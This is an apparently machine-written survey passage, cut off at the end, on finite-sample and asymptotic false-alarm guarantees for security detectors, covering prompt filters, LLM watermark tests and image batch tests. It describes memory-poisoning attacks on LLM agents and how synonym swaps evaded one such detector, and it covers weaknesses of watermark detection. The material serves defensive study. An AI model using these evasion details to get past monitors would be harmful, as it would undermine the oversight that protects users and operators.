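# Asymptotic and finite-sample error guarantees for distribution-based detectors in machine-learning security

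## What a false-alarm guarantee says, and why sample size matters

An attacker of a machine-learning system may alter an image so that a classifier misclassifies it, plant a hidden trigger in a model before someone downloads it, or copy a commercial model by sending it many queries. Defenders rarely know what the next attack will look like, so many of their tools model only the benign case. A distribution-based detector computes a statistic from an input, a batch of data, a model or a stream of queries, and raises an alarm when that statistic would be unlikely if nothing were wrong. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give the usual reason for building one: a classifier trained on known unsafe examples may fail on new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm, while a model of safe inputs needs no unsafe examples.

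A detector raises a false alarm when it flags benign data that happen to look strange. Suppose a designer aims for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but has only ten benign examples from which to set the threshold. With a standard formula, the actual rate will average 0.8%. For a filter that screens a million harmless requests a day, that means an average of 8,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Some detectors come with a bound that covers samples this small, while others have one that takes hold only as the sample grows.

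### A detector as a hypothesis test

In statistical terms, such a detector is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that there is nothing to detect, for example that the prompt comes from an ordinary user, the model has no backdoor, or the text carries no watermark. The detector reduces the data to one number, the statistic T, and large values of T are evidence against the null hypothesis. The distribution of T under the null hypothesis is called the null distribution. The operator picks a threshold c, and the detector raises an alarm when T > c.

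The false-alarm rate, also called the type I error rate or false positive rate, is the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection rate, or power, is the probability of an alarm when there is an attack. Lowering the threshold c raises both, so the usual practice is to fix a nominal level α, the intended false-alarm rate, and choose c to match it. Equivalently, the detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. The p-value is the probability, if nothing is wrong, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed.

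All of this requires the null distribution, and detectors differ in where they get it:

- **One score against benign scores.** A prompt filter gives each prompt a suspicion score and compares it with the scores of a calibration set, a collection of prompts that the operator trusts to be harmless.
- **One batch against another.** A detector measures the distance between a batch of incoming images and a stored clean batch. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions estimated from a sample of each. Pooling the two batches and reshuffling them gives an idea of how large the distance gets by chance.
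- **A statistic whose null distribution follows from theory.** A watermark detector can count how many words of a text fall on a secret list. If the writer did not know the list, each word lands on it with a known probability, and the count behaves like a number of heads in coin tossing. The operator needs no benign examples.

The sample size n is the number of calibration scores for the prompt filter, the number of images per batch for the batch comparison, and the text length for the watermark. Ten calibration prompts may be too few even when a 2,000-word text is long enough.

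### A limit and an inequality

Let B stand for the set of distributions that the data might have when nothing is wrong, and Pr_P for probability under one of them, P. The two kinds of guarantee are then:

| Asymptotic guarantee | Finite-sample guarantee |
|---|---|
| For every P in B: lim sup Pr_P(alarm) ≤ α as n → ∞ | For every n ≥ 1 and every P in B: Pr_P(alarm) ≤ α |

The limit on the left does not bound the false-alarm rate at n = 50, or even at n = 5,000. It also fixes P before letting n grow, so each benign distribution may need a different sample size before the rate comes near α, as *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) points out. At any given n, some benign distribution may still give too many alarms. Statisticians call this guarantee pointwise validity. A stronger guarantee, uniform validity, takes the worst P in B at each n before letting n grow.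 *Differentially Private Conditional Independence Testing* (2023) says a test should usually have at least uniform validity, and *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026) warns that tests without it can have badly distorted error rates under realistic distributions, even in large samples.

The difference between pointwise and uniform validity matters in practice because most widely used tests claim only the pointwise version, according to *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026). Its example is the t-test, which checks whether a mean is zero. Over all distributions with finite variance, the t-test is pointwise valid and will detect any non-zero mean given enough data. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no uniformly valid test over the same distributions can do this, and that its detection rate never exceeds α in the limit. This is because some distributions have a mean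 that depends heavily on a rare, enormous value, which a sample of size n will almost certainly miss. The strength of a guarantee therefore depends on the set B of distributions it covers. If B contains only Gaussian distributions, the t-test is exact at every n.

Uniform validity comes close to a finite-sample guarantee. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, prove that any uniformly valid confidence procedure yields one that is valid at every n, at a slightly worse level. Their construction returns every possible value, which is uninformative, until n passes some n*, and the original procedure's answer after that. The equivalent detector would raise no alarms until n passes n*. Uniform validity guarantees that such an n* exists but doesn't give its value.

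Detectors with finite-sample guarantees are often conservative, meaning that their true false-alarm rate lies below α. Their thresholds are higher than necessary, so they usually miss attacks that a detector with a lower threshold would catch. Some conservatism is unavoidable. For example, Derumigny and colleagues show that no confidence procedure for the unknown bias of a coin is both valid at every n and uniformly exact in the limit.

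### One calibration set or the average over many

A threshold computed from a calibration set depends on which benign scores happen to be in that set. If they are unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses that threshold.

A marginal guarantee bounds the probability of a false alarm, averaged over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. Under a calibration-conditional guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the detector built from that set has a false-alarm rate of at most α on future benign inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain the difference by imagining many researchers who each collect their own data. Under a marginal guarantee, the researchers' detectors meet the false-alarm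 limit on average, while under a calibration-conditional guarantee, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the researchers have a detector that meets it. The second guarantee is more useful to a company that has paid for one expensive data set and will use only that one.

Factory engineers have long faced this problem with control charts, which signal when a measurement from a production line leaves its usual range. They estimate the limits of that range from an initial reference sample and then use them for some time without re-estimating them. For this reason, *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) argues that performance given that one sample matters more than the average over samples. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely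 even when the average time to a false alarm goes up. The average rises because a few charts happen to have very wide limits and almost never signal.

The same reasoning applies to a security team with one calibration set and one threshold. A marginal guarantee suits a team that recalibrates often on fresh data, because false-alarm rates above and below the average then even out. It gives little assurance about a threshold that stays in place for a year, because the realised false-alarm rate can differ from the average, and by more when the calibration set is smaller.

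### Where the bounds come from

Asymptotic guarantees come from limit theorems. By the best known, the central limit theorem, the standardised sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian, so the designer can read a threshold off the normal table. This takes little computation and requires few assumptions about the data, but the relative error of the approximation tends to be largest far out in the tail, where the threshold lies when α is small.

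Concentration inequalities limit how far a sample can stray from the distribution behind it, at every n. Chen and colleagues use one of them, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, to analyse a threshold set so that a share of at most α of m independent safe calibration scores lies above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is then at most

α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

This guarantee is calibration-conditional and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is loose when α is small. With m = 200 and δ = 5%, the second term is 9.6 percentage points, so a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate is guaranteed only a rate of at most 10.6%. Shrinking that term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million calibration scores.

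If the assumptions completely determine the statistic's null distribution, the threshold is exact at every sample size n, which avoids the slack. Derumigny and colleagues stress that this is rare when the target is a parameter such as a mean, and give Student's interval for Gaussian data as the classical example. Ranks give exact results in more settings because they require only a symmetry between the new observation and the old ones.

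### The rank lemma

Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable variables therefore need not be independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For a detector, the assumption is that if nothing is wrong, swapping the new score with any calibration score leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. Calibrating on last year's users and testing on this year's may break this assumption.

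*Lemma.* Let S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ be exchangeable. Sᵢ counts as one of the k largest only if at most k of the n+1 values, including Sᵢ itself, are greater than or equal to Sᵢ. Then Sₙ₊₁ is one of the k largest with probability at most k/(n+1).

*Proof.* Let A be the set of indices whose values count as one of the k largest. If A is not empty, pick the index i in A with the smallest value. Every member of A has a value of at least Sᵢ, and at most k values are that large, so A has at most k members. The expected size of A is therefore at most k. That expected size is also the sum, over the n+1 indices, of the probability that each belongs to A, and exchangeability makes these probabilities equal. Each is thus at most k/(n+1). ∎

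Under the rule for ties, A can have fewer than k members. For example, if five values tie for first place and k = 1, none of them counts and the detector raises no alarm. Without ties, A has exactly k members and the bound becomes an equality.

To use the lemma, take the n calibration scores and the new score, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / (n + 1).

The probability that p ≤ α is at most α, for every n and every benign distribution. Bates and colleagues call p a conformal p-value (in their convention, small scores are suspicious). The bound holds for any scoring function, however crude, provided that the designer did not fit the function on the calibration examples. This guarantee is marginal. A calibration-conditional guarantee requires a stricter threshold and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, independent calibration points, since exchangeability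 alone does not ensure that the distribution of the calibration scores converges to the true distribution.

Batch comparisons use the same lemma. The operator pools the two batches, reshuffles them M times, and recomputes the distance after each shuffle. If both batches come from the same distribution, the original distance and the M reshuffled ones are exchangeable, and the formula for p applies with M, which is limited only by computing time, in place of n. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the added 1 is necessary because p could otherwise equal zero even when the distributions match.

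A prompt filter does not have this freedom, because p can never fall below 1/(n+1). With 10 benign scores, the smallest usable level is 9.1%. At α = 0.1%, the rank rule cannot raise an alarm until n reaches 999. Calibration sets in current work are often smaller than that. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, calibrates thresholds for false-alarm budgets of 5% and 1% on 200 benign prompts in one of its two settings. At a 1% level with 200 scores, the rank rule raises an alarm only if at most one calibration score equals or exceeds the new one, so the two highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold.

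### Ten Gaussian scores

Assuming a shape for the benign distribution gets around the floor on p, but some risk remains even when the assumption is true. Suppose benign scores are independent and exactly Gaussian, with unknown mean and standard deviation, and the designer wants α = 0.1%. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with that probability, so the designer sets the threshold at x̄ + 3.09s, where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of n calibration scores.

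The false-alarm rate of this rule has an exact formula. For a new benign score X, the difference X − x̄ is Gaussian with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), because x̄ has an error of its own, and it is independent of s. Hence

(X − x̄) / ( s√(1 + 1/n) )

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that such a variable exceeds 3.09/√(1 + 1/n). For n = 10 that is the chance that a t variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.95, which is 0.82%.

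| Calibration scores n | False-alarm rate with 3.09s | Multiplier of s that gives exactly 0.1% | Smallest level for the rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82% | 4.51 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.36% | 3.67 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.18% | 3.30 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0.12% | 3.14 | 0.5% |

Underestimating s adds more false alarms than overestimating it by the same amount removes, because a lower threshold falls where the Gaussian curve is much higher. The false-alarm rate depends only on n, not on the mean or standard deviation, so it converges uniformly to 0.1% as n grows. But even though the model is correct and the strong form of the asymptotic guarantee holds, with ten scores the detector raises eight times as many false alarms as its designer intended.

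Replacing 3.09 with the matching t quantile times √(1 + 1/n) gives the third column and a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% at every n ≥ 2, but the detector then catches fewer attacks. Suppose an attack's scores have the same spread as benign scores but a mean four standard deviations higher. A designer who knew the benign mean and standard deviation would catch 82% of such attacks, while one with ten calibration scores and the multiplier 4.51 would catch about 40%. The 0.1% rate is also marginal, meaning that it is an average over calibration sets, and with ten scores the rate varies widely from set to set.

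Uncorrected thresholds are still in use. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) proposes a detector of the same name to protect the long-term memory of language-model agents, where an attacker can plant an entry that the agent will retrieve in later sessions. The detector scores each candidate entry by its similarity to recent queries and rejects the entry if the score exceeds the benign mean plus κ standard deviations. The main experiments use κ = 2 and 50 benign entries for calibration. If the scores were Gaussian, this rule would have a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, compared with 2.3% if the mean and standard deviation were known, so at κ = 2 the limited sample size raises the rate only slightly.

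The shape of the score distribution has a larger effect on the false-alarm rate. Gowda tested six encoders, the models that turn text into the vectors used to compute similarity. The measured false-alarm rate was 0.000 on five of them, but between 8.6% and 13.8% on the sixth, BGE-Large, which is three to five times the Gaussian figure. Gowda attributes this to a broader spread of vectors on that encoder. Raising κ to 2.5 removed the false alarms there but cut the detection rate for one attack from 0.80 to 0.60. Gowda also gives a finite-sample bound, based on the same inequality that Chen and colleagues use, and reports a value of 9.6% for 200 calibration entries. For the 50 entries used in the main experiments, the bound is 19.2%.

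### Missed attacks

All the bounds so far concern false alarms, and benign data alone cannot give a bound on missed attacks. The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold and the benign distribution, which the calibration set samples, but the detection rate also depends on the distribution of scores under attack, and a benign sample of any size provides no information about that distribution. If an attacker's inputs have the same score distribution as benign inputs, they trigger alarms only at the false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues state this limitation right after their bound. Gowda bounds the detection rate only by assuming that a new attack's scores lie close to those of an attack already sampled.

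At κ = 2, MEMSAD raised no false alarms in its main test but missed most of the planted entries. It caught 40% of those from one attack, 20% from a second, and none from a third, AgentPoison, which optimises a trigger phrase. Detection of AgentPoison rose to 100% when Gowda calibrated the detector with queries that contained the trigger, but this requires knowledge about the attack. An attacker who knew the threshold and replaced four or five words per entry with synonyms evaded the detector in 80 to 100% of cases, and the agent retrieved the planted entries as often as before.

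## Detecting watermarked text

A company that runs a language model can mark the model's output by letting a secret key influence the choice of words. Anyone with the key can later test whether a text carries the mark. A false alarm occurs when the test attributes a text to the model that the model did not help write, such as an essay a student wrote unaided. Because the provider generates the randomness behind the mark, it can work out how unmarked text should score and easily derive a bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at every text length. The early detectors instead relied on the central limit theorem, and at low nominal levels they raised far more false alarms than intended.

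### Two ways to mark a text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The two best-known watermarks alter this draw. They hash the previous h tokens, called the context, together with the secret key, and use the output as a random seed. Each new context gives a new seed.

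In a green-list watermark, the seed selects a share γ of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as the green list for the next token, and the model makes green tokens more likely. The detector rebuilds the green list at every position and counts the green tokens. If the writer does not know the key, each token is green with probability γ. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) study this scheme in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, and several of them had introduced it earlier that year.

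Scott Aaronson's watermark changes how the model draws each token but not the token probabilities. The seed gives every token v a number r_v between 0 and 1, and the model picks the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v), where p_v is the probability the model assigned to v. Averaged over keys, each token still appears with probability p_v, but the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1. The detector sums −ln(1 − r) over the text's T tokens. In unmarked text each r is uniform, so each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, report that OpenAI has implemented this scheme internally.

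For both schemes, the null hypothesis is that the author wrote the text independently of the key. This covers human writing and the output of other models, but not text from someone who quotes watermarked text at length or from a forger who has worked out the green lists.

### The z-test and the exact tails

If S of the T tokens are green, the usual statistic is

z = (S − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T).

The z-test computes the p-value by treating z as a standard Gaussian variable. Aaronson's score has mean and variance both equal to T under the null hypothesis, so its z-statistic is (score − T)/√T.

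Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, replace both approximations with exact formulas. If the colours of different tokens are independent, S follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value of a text with s green tokens is

P(S ≥ s) = I_γ(s, T − s + 1),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard routine in statistical software. (The paper writes the left side as P(S > s), but the formula includes s itself, as a p-value should.) Aaronson's score is a sum of T independent exponential variables, so it follows a gamma distribution with shape T, and the p-value of a score s is Γ(T, s)/Γ(T), with the upper incomplete gamma function in the numerator. Both formulas hold at every T and cost no more to compute than a z-score. The gamma test is exact at any α. The binomial test is slightly conservative,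 because a count moves in whole steps and can rarely hit α exactly.

### Why the central limit theorem says little at one in a million

False accusations are harmful and providers may scan millions of texts, so watermark detectors often aim for a false-positive rate α of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the true distribution function of z for a text of T tokens differs from the Gaussian one by at most Cρ/(σ³√T), where σ is the standard deviation of a single term, ρ is its third absolute central moment, and C is a constant slightly below 0.5. For γ = 1/4 the ratio ρ/σ³ is 1.44, and at T = 256 the bound is about 0.04. If the test is set for a rate of 10⁻⁶, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the true rate is below about 4%. Shrinking the bound to 10⁻⁶ would take a text of more than 400 billion tokens.

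The actual error is much smaller than this worst case but still large relative to α. Suppose a text of 256 tokens has 97 green tokens, with γ = 1/4. An unmarked text of that length has 64 on average.

| Method | p-value for 97 green tokens | Green tokens needed for an alarm at α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian tail (z = 4.76) | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 97 |
| Exact binomial tail | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 99 |
| Chernoff bound | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 103 |
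| Hoeffding bound | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 107 |

The Chernoff bound is exp(−T·KL), where KL = q ln(q/γ) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−γ)) and q = s/T. The Hoeffding bound, exp(−2T(q−γ)²), is looser because it does not account for the variance, which is lower when a token is green with probability 1/4 than with probability 1/2.

With the z-test, the operator flags this text as watermarked, but the false-alarm rate at that threshold is 3.5 times what the operator intended. The rate is higher because the binomial distribution is skewed when γ is below one half, with a longer right tail than the Gaussian. A standard correction multiplies the Gaussian tail by roughly exp(κz³/6), where κ is the skewness, here 0.072. Because the exponent grows with the cube of z, the factor is only 1.1 at z = 2 but 3.7 at z = 4.76. With ten times as much text, the factor at z = 4.76 would still be 1.5. Aaronson's score is more skewed,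 and for 256 tokens a Gaussian threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ gives a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The two bounds in the table also give finite-sample guarantees, but they are loose, so they miss more watermarked texts than the exact test. Suppose a weak watermark makes 40% of the tokens green. At α = 10⁻⁶, the exact test detects about 69% of such 256-token texts, the Chernoff threshold 49% and the Hoeffding threshold 30%. When the null distribution is known exactly, a valid test at T = 256 needs a threshold only two green tokens above the asymptotic one. The remaining loss in detection comes from using an inequality where an exact formula exists.

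### Repeated text

All these calculations assume that the T tokens are independent draws. Until the summer of 2023, researchers had checked false-alarm rates on only about 500 unmarked texts, far too few to detect a failure at 10⁻⁶. Fernandez and colleagues took 100,000 passages of 256 tokens from the multilingual Wikipedia and scored each one under ten different keys, giving a million results for each watermark and each context length h. The measured false-alarm rates with z-tests were much higher than the nominal ones. Longer contexts narrowed the gap, but they estimated that h would have to be far above 8 to make the p-values reliable. A context that long makes the watermark fragile, because changing one token alters the seeds for the next h tokens.

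Switching to exact tail probabilities brought the false-positive rates closer to α, but they were still too high because of repeated text. The hash function returns the same seed whenever a context recurs, so the detector counts a repeated phrase many times even though its score comes from a single random draw. One unwatermarked passage, an encyclopedia entry followed by a long run of repeated tokens, had a p-value of about 10⁻²¹.

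A simple case shows how such a number can arise. Let a 256-token text contain one combination of context and token 100 times, with no other repetition, and let γ be 1/4. With probability 1/4, that combination is green and all 100 occurrences count as green. The other 156 tokens add about 39, so the total is about 139 green tokens, which gives an exact binomial p-value of around 10⁻²³. The text is therefore flagged under roughly one key in four at any practical α. The binomial formula is exact for 256 independent draws, but this text has only 157 because the 100 repeated occurrences share one draw.

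A detector can correct for this by skipping repeats, either every token whose context has occurred before or only those whose context and token have occurred together before. Fernandez and colleagues prefer skipping repeated context–token tuples because it leaves more tokens to score and also works at h = 0, where every position shares one green list. Combining this rule with the exact tails brought the measured false-alarm rates into line with the theoretical ones at every context length except h = 0, where false alarms remained slightly too frequent.

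That exception may arise because at h = 0 the key gives each token the same colour in every text. A key that happens to make common words green raises the score of almost every text, and ten keys are too few to average this out. The exact p-value therefore gives only a marginal guarantee, averaged over keys, and a provider who keeps one key for years may have a higher false-positive rate than the average.

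Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how the z-score threshold needed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% varies with text length. The normal approximation gives 3.09, but very short texts needed a threshold close to 4. Under the binomial distribution, in a text of ten tokens with γ = 1/4, seven green tokens give z = 3.29, but seven or more occur by chance 0.35% of the time. The threshold must therefore rise to the next possible count, eight, which has z = 4.02. As texts grew longer, the approximation improved, and the required threshold settled near 3.09 if the detector skipped repeats. It stayed above 3.09 if the detector counted them, because greater length does not remove the dependence that repeats create.

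In *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2024) present a watermark called DiPmark and test two detection thresholds on 500 unmarked texts. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the z-test flagged 12 texts (2.4%), while a threshold from a concentration bound flagged 4 (0.8%, which the paper gives as 0.5%). They attribute the difference to the imprecise Gaussian approximation, and illustrate it with a 100-token text that has 57 green tokens when half the vocabulary is green. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.08 and their bound gives 0.37. The exact binomial value is 0.097, so most of that gap comes from the looseness of the bound, and an exact test at the 10% level would flag the text, as the z-test would.

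The normal approximation cannot account for the 12 alarms either. With half the vocabulary green, the binomial distribution is symmetric. At 260 tokens, the length used in the paper's other detection tests, a z-test set to 1% has an exact false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Repeated contexts are a more likely cause, since the published detector scores every occurrence. Under independence, the more cautious threshold would give a rate of about 0.1%, so its four alarms also suggest dependence, though the bound happened to be loose enough to offset the effect.

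No choice of hash function can prevent pseudorandom collisions, because people repeat themselves. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, give examples from *The Great Gatsby*, *Moby-Dick* and *Julius Caesar*, and note that code and lists are more repetitive still. They divide a text into the smallest groups of tokens that are independent of one another, and look for the detection rule with the best worst-case performance. For Aaronson's watermark, the rule they derive discards the repeats, so this common fix lowers the detection rate little, if at all. In the inverse transform watermark, two different tokens that follow the same context share a random number, so the best rule has to account for their dependence even after duplicates are removed.

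### A threshold that depends on the text

Another option is to keep the repeats and raise the threshold for repetitive texts. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, do this for a watermark with one fixed green list, which is harder to erase by editing. For a given text of n tokens, let C be the number of times its most frequent token occurs, and let V be the sum of the squared counts of all its tokens, divided by n. If no token repeats, V = 1. If the text consists of one token over and over, V = n. With probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of the green list,

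z ≤ √( 64 V ln(9/α) / (1−γ) ) + 16 C ln(9/α) / √( nγ(1−γ) ).

A token that occurs m times contributes m² to the variance of the green count instead of m, so repetition increases the standard deviation of z by a factor of about √V. The operator can compute V and C from the text and use them to set a threshold that is valid at the text's actual length. This assumes only that the text does not depend on the key.

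The theorem helps explain what drives false alarms, but its bound is much too loose to use as a threshold. With γ = 1/2, α = 1% and 200 tokens, the bound is about 45 even if no token repeats, while a text of entirely green tokens reaches only z = 14.1. Longer texts do not help in ordinary English. If a single token such as "the" makes up 5% of the text, the bound exceeds 1.4√n, but z can never exceed √n, so the detector would never raise an alarm. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead suggest a default threshold of z = 6 for texts of 200 tokens, and for comparisons they tune the threshold to a measured false-alarm rate of 1% or 10%.

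### Missed watermarks

Unlike most defenders, a watermark's designer chooses the signal to be detected, which makes some analysis of the detection rate possible. Li and colleagues start from a pivotal statistic, a quantity computed from each token and its random seed whose distribution in unmarked text is the same whatever the author's style, which fixes the false-alarm rate. In marked text, the distribution depends on the model's probabilities for each token, which are unavailable to the detector. They therefore consider a class of possible probabilities and use large-deviation theory, which describes how fast the chance of a rare event shrinks, to calculate the worst-case rate at which missed detections decline as the text grows.

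Li and colleagues derive the score that is optimal by this measure. It is more efficient than Aaronson's sum of −ln(1 − r), and it beat the existing rules for his watermark in their numerical experiments. Control of false alarms can be exact at any text length, but the formula for missed watermarks is asymptotic. Both guarantees assume that the seeds are independent. Cai and colleagues later dropped that assumption and replaced the asymptotic measure of efficiency with a non-asymptotic one.

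Detection rates can be modest at strict significance levels. Fernandez and colleagues watermarked answers from Guanaco-7b, a small chatbot, and applied their corrected tests at α = 10⁻⁵. With a context of one token, the green-list test detected 41% of answers at a medium watermark strength and 88% at the strongest setting, which also changed the text more. Randomly replacing tokens with probability 0.3 reduced these rates to 5% and 58%. The same replacement reduced detection of Aaronson's watermark from 35% to 4% at its lowest temperature setting, where the model's choices are most predictable.

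### Many keys and many windows

A provider that wants to know which user generated a text can give each user a separate key, score the text under all K keys and raise an alarm if the highest score passes the threshold. Each key is another chance for unmarked text to score high. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is at most Kα. At α = 10⁻⁵, the chance is about 1% for a thousand users and 63% for a hundred thousand.

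Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, derive a bound of this form for Aaronson's watermark and measure how often unmarked texts trigger the detector. The rate was 17.8% with 20 keys and 29.5% with 2,000 keys. These rates are high because Fu and Russell chose the thresholds by searching on 500 development texts instead of fixing α, so the rates reflect a trade-off between the two kinds of error and not a failed guarantee. At a fixed threshold, the bound grows at most linearly with the number of keys, although Fu and Russell describe the growth as exponential.

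As a remedy, they reserve some tokens for a mark common to all users, which the detector tests once, and use the others to identify the user. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 keys, this cut the false-alarm rate from 23.1% to 10.9%, but the detector got both the presence of a mark and the user right for 71.5% of texts, down from 75.4%.

A simpler solution with an exact test is to run each of the K tests at level α/K. This raises the threshold only moderately because the tail falls so steeply. In the example with 256 tokens and γ = 1/4, keeping the overall rate at 10⁻⁶ with a thousand keys means testing each at 10⁻⁹, which raises the threshold from 99 green tokens to 109. A Gaussian approximation is even less accurate at such levels than at 10⁻⁶, so the exact formula is most useful to providers with many users.

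The same arithmetic applies when a detector searches a long document for a marked passage. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta that builds on Aaronson's scheme. Its detector tests windows of several sizes and multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. It also tests the full text and combinations of windows, then multiplies the smallest of the three resulting p-values by three. With 400 marked tokens inside a longer Wikipedia text, a single test of the full document was no longer significant at the 1% level beyond about 4,000 tokens. The window search still gave p-values below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000 tokens, after all corrections.

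### How detectors set their thresholds in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 some detectors routinely applied the lessons of 2023. Sander and colleagues use the gamma tail and score each context–token tuple once. They also give more weight to tokens that were hard to predict, because a token the model was almost certain to choose carries little trace of the key. A weighted sum of exponential variables no longer follows a gamma distribution, and the exact formula for its distribution is numerically unstable, so they fit a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. Its shape parameter is (Σwᵢ)² / (θΣwᵢ²), where the wᵢ are the weights and θ is 1 for a single key and 0.82 for TextSeal's default mixture of two keys.

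This is also an approximation, but its tail has the right kind of skew. Sander and colleagues checked it on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Without weights, the measured false-alarm rate followed the nominal rate closely down to about 10⁻⁴, and with weights it never exceeded the nominal rate. A million passages yield about a hundred false alarms at a rate of 10⁻⁴, which is enough for a fair comparison, but only about one at 10⁻⁶, so a claim at that level still depends on the formula.

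Google's SynthID-Text, the watermark in its Gemini models, has two detectors. One is a z-test, and the other is trained on examples to estimate the probability that a text is marked. Sander and colleagues used the z-test in their comparison because, they argued, the trained detector has no controlled false-alarm rate and its output depends on the kind of text in its training data.

Other recent detectors use unmarked text to correct the theoretical threshold. *ChainMark* (2026) sets a Gaussian threshold of 2.326 for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% but measures 2.1%, which it attributes to dependence between tokens. Recomputing the score's mean and standard deviation from unmarked text lowers the rate to 1.2%. This correction still assumes a Gaussian null distribution, so it offers little assurance at much smaller nominal rates. It also requires benign examples, which the theoretical threshold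 does not, and its accuracy depends on how closely the calibration texts resemble those the detector will be used on.

*DenMark* (2026), a watermark for language models that generate text by diffusion instead of left to right, uses calibrated thresholds from the start, with a separate one for each 25-token range of text length. Its evaluation reports the false-alarm rate for each of 100 keys. At a nominal rate of 1% on the model LLaDA-8B, the average was 0.61% and the worst key had 0.96%, so none exceeded the nominal level. For a provider with one key, these per-key results are more informative than an average.

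Some watermark detectors are still validated on small samples. *TANGO* (2026), another watermark for diffusion models, raises an alarm at z > 4, where the Gaussian tail probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. On LLaDA, none of 500 natural texts crossed this threshold, and their scores were on average lower than the theory predicts, which makes the test conservative. But zero alarms in 500 texts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.74%, by the Clopper–Pearson interval that the paper reports. Confirming the Gaussian figure this way would take about 116,000 texts without an alarm.

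Some detectors also run while the text is still arriving. If they repeat an ordinary test after every token, each test gives unmarked text another chance of a false alarm. An e-process limits the overall chance. It is a nonnegative running score whose expected value on unmarked text is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this score ever reaches 1/α on unmarked text is at most α, so the detector can check after each token and stop as soon as the score reaches that threshold. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) compares this classical threshold with one calibrated to a reference null distribution, using watermark detection as its real-model experiment. Ville's bound holds at every text length, but only if the scores of unmarked text satisfy the theory's assumptions. A repeated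 phrase violates those assumptions, as it does for the binomial test.

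## Testing a batch of images for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In an image, the alteration can be too small to see. A detector may miss a single altered image, but a whole batch can differ from clean images in ways that a statistical test picks up. A two-sample test compares an incoming batch with a stored clean one to check whether both came from the same distribution.

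The distribution of natural photographs has no known formula, so the detection threshold has to come from the images themselves, whereas a watermark provider can calculate how unmarked text should score. Shuffling the test batch together with a batch of clean images gives a threshold that is valid at every batch size, provided that clean images are exchangeable. Faster or more flexible methods have only asymptotic guarantees.

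### A distance between two batches

Most of these tests use the MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. If x and x′ are independent draws from a distribution P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q, then

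MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that for some kernels, including the Gaussian, the MMD is zero only if P = Q. The name comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference, over a class of smooth functions f, between the mean of f under P and its mean under Q.

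With n images in one batch and m in the other, an unbiased estimate is

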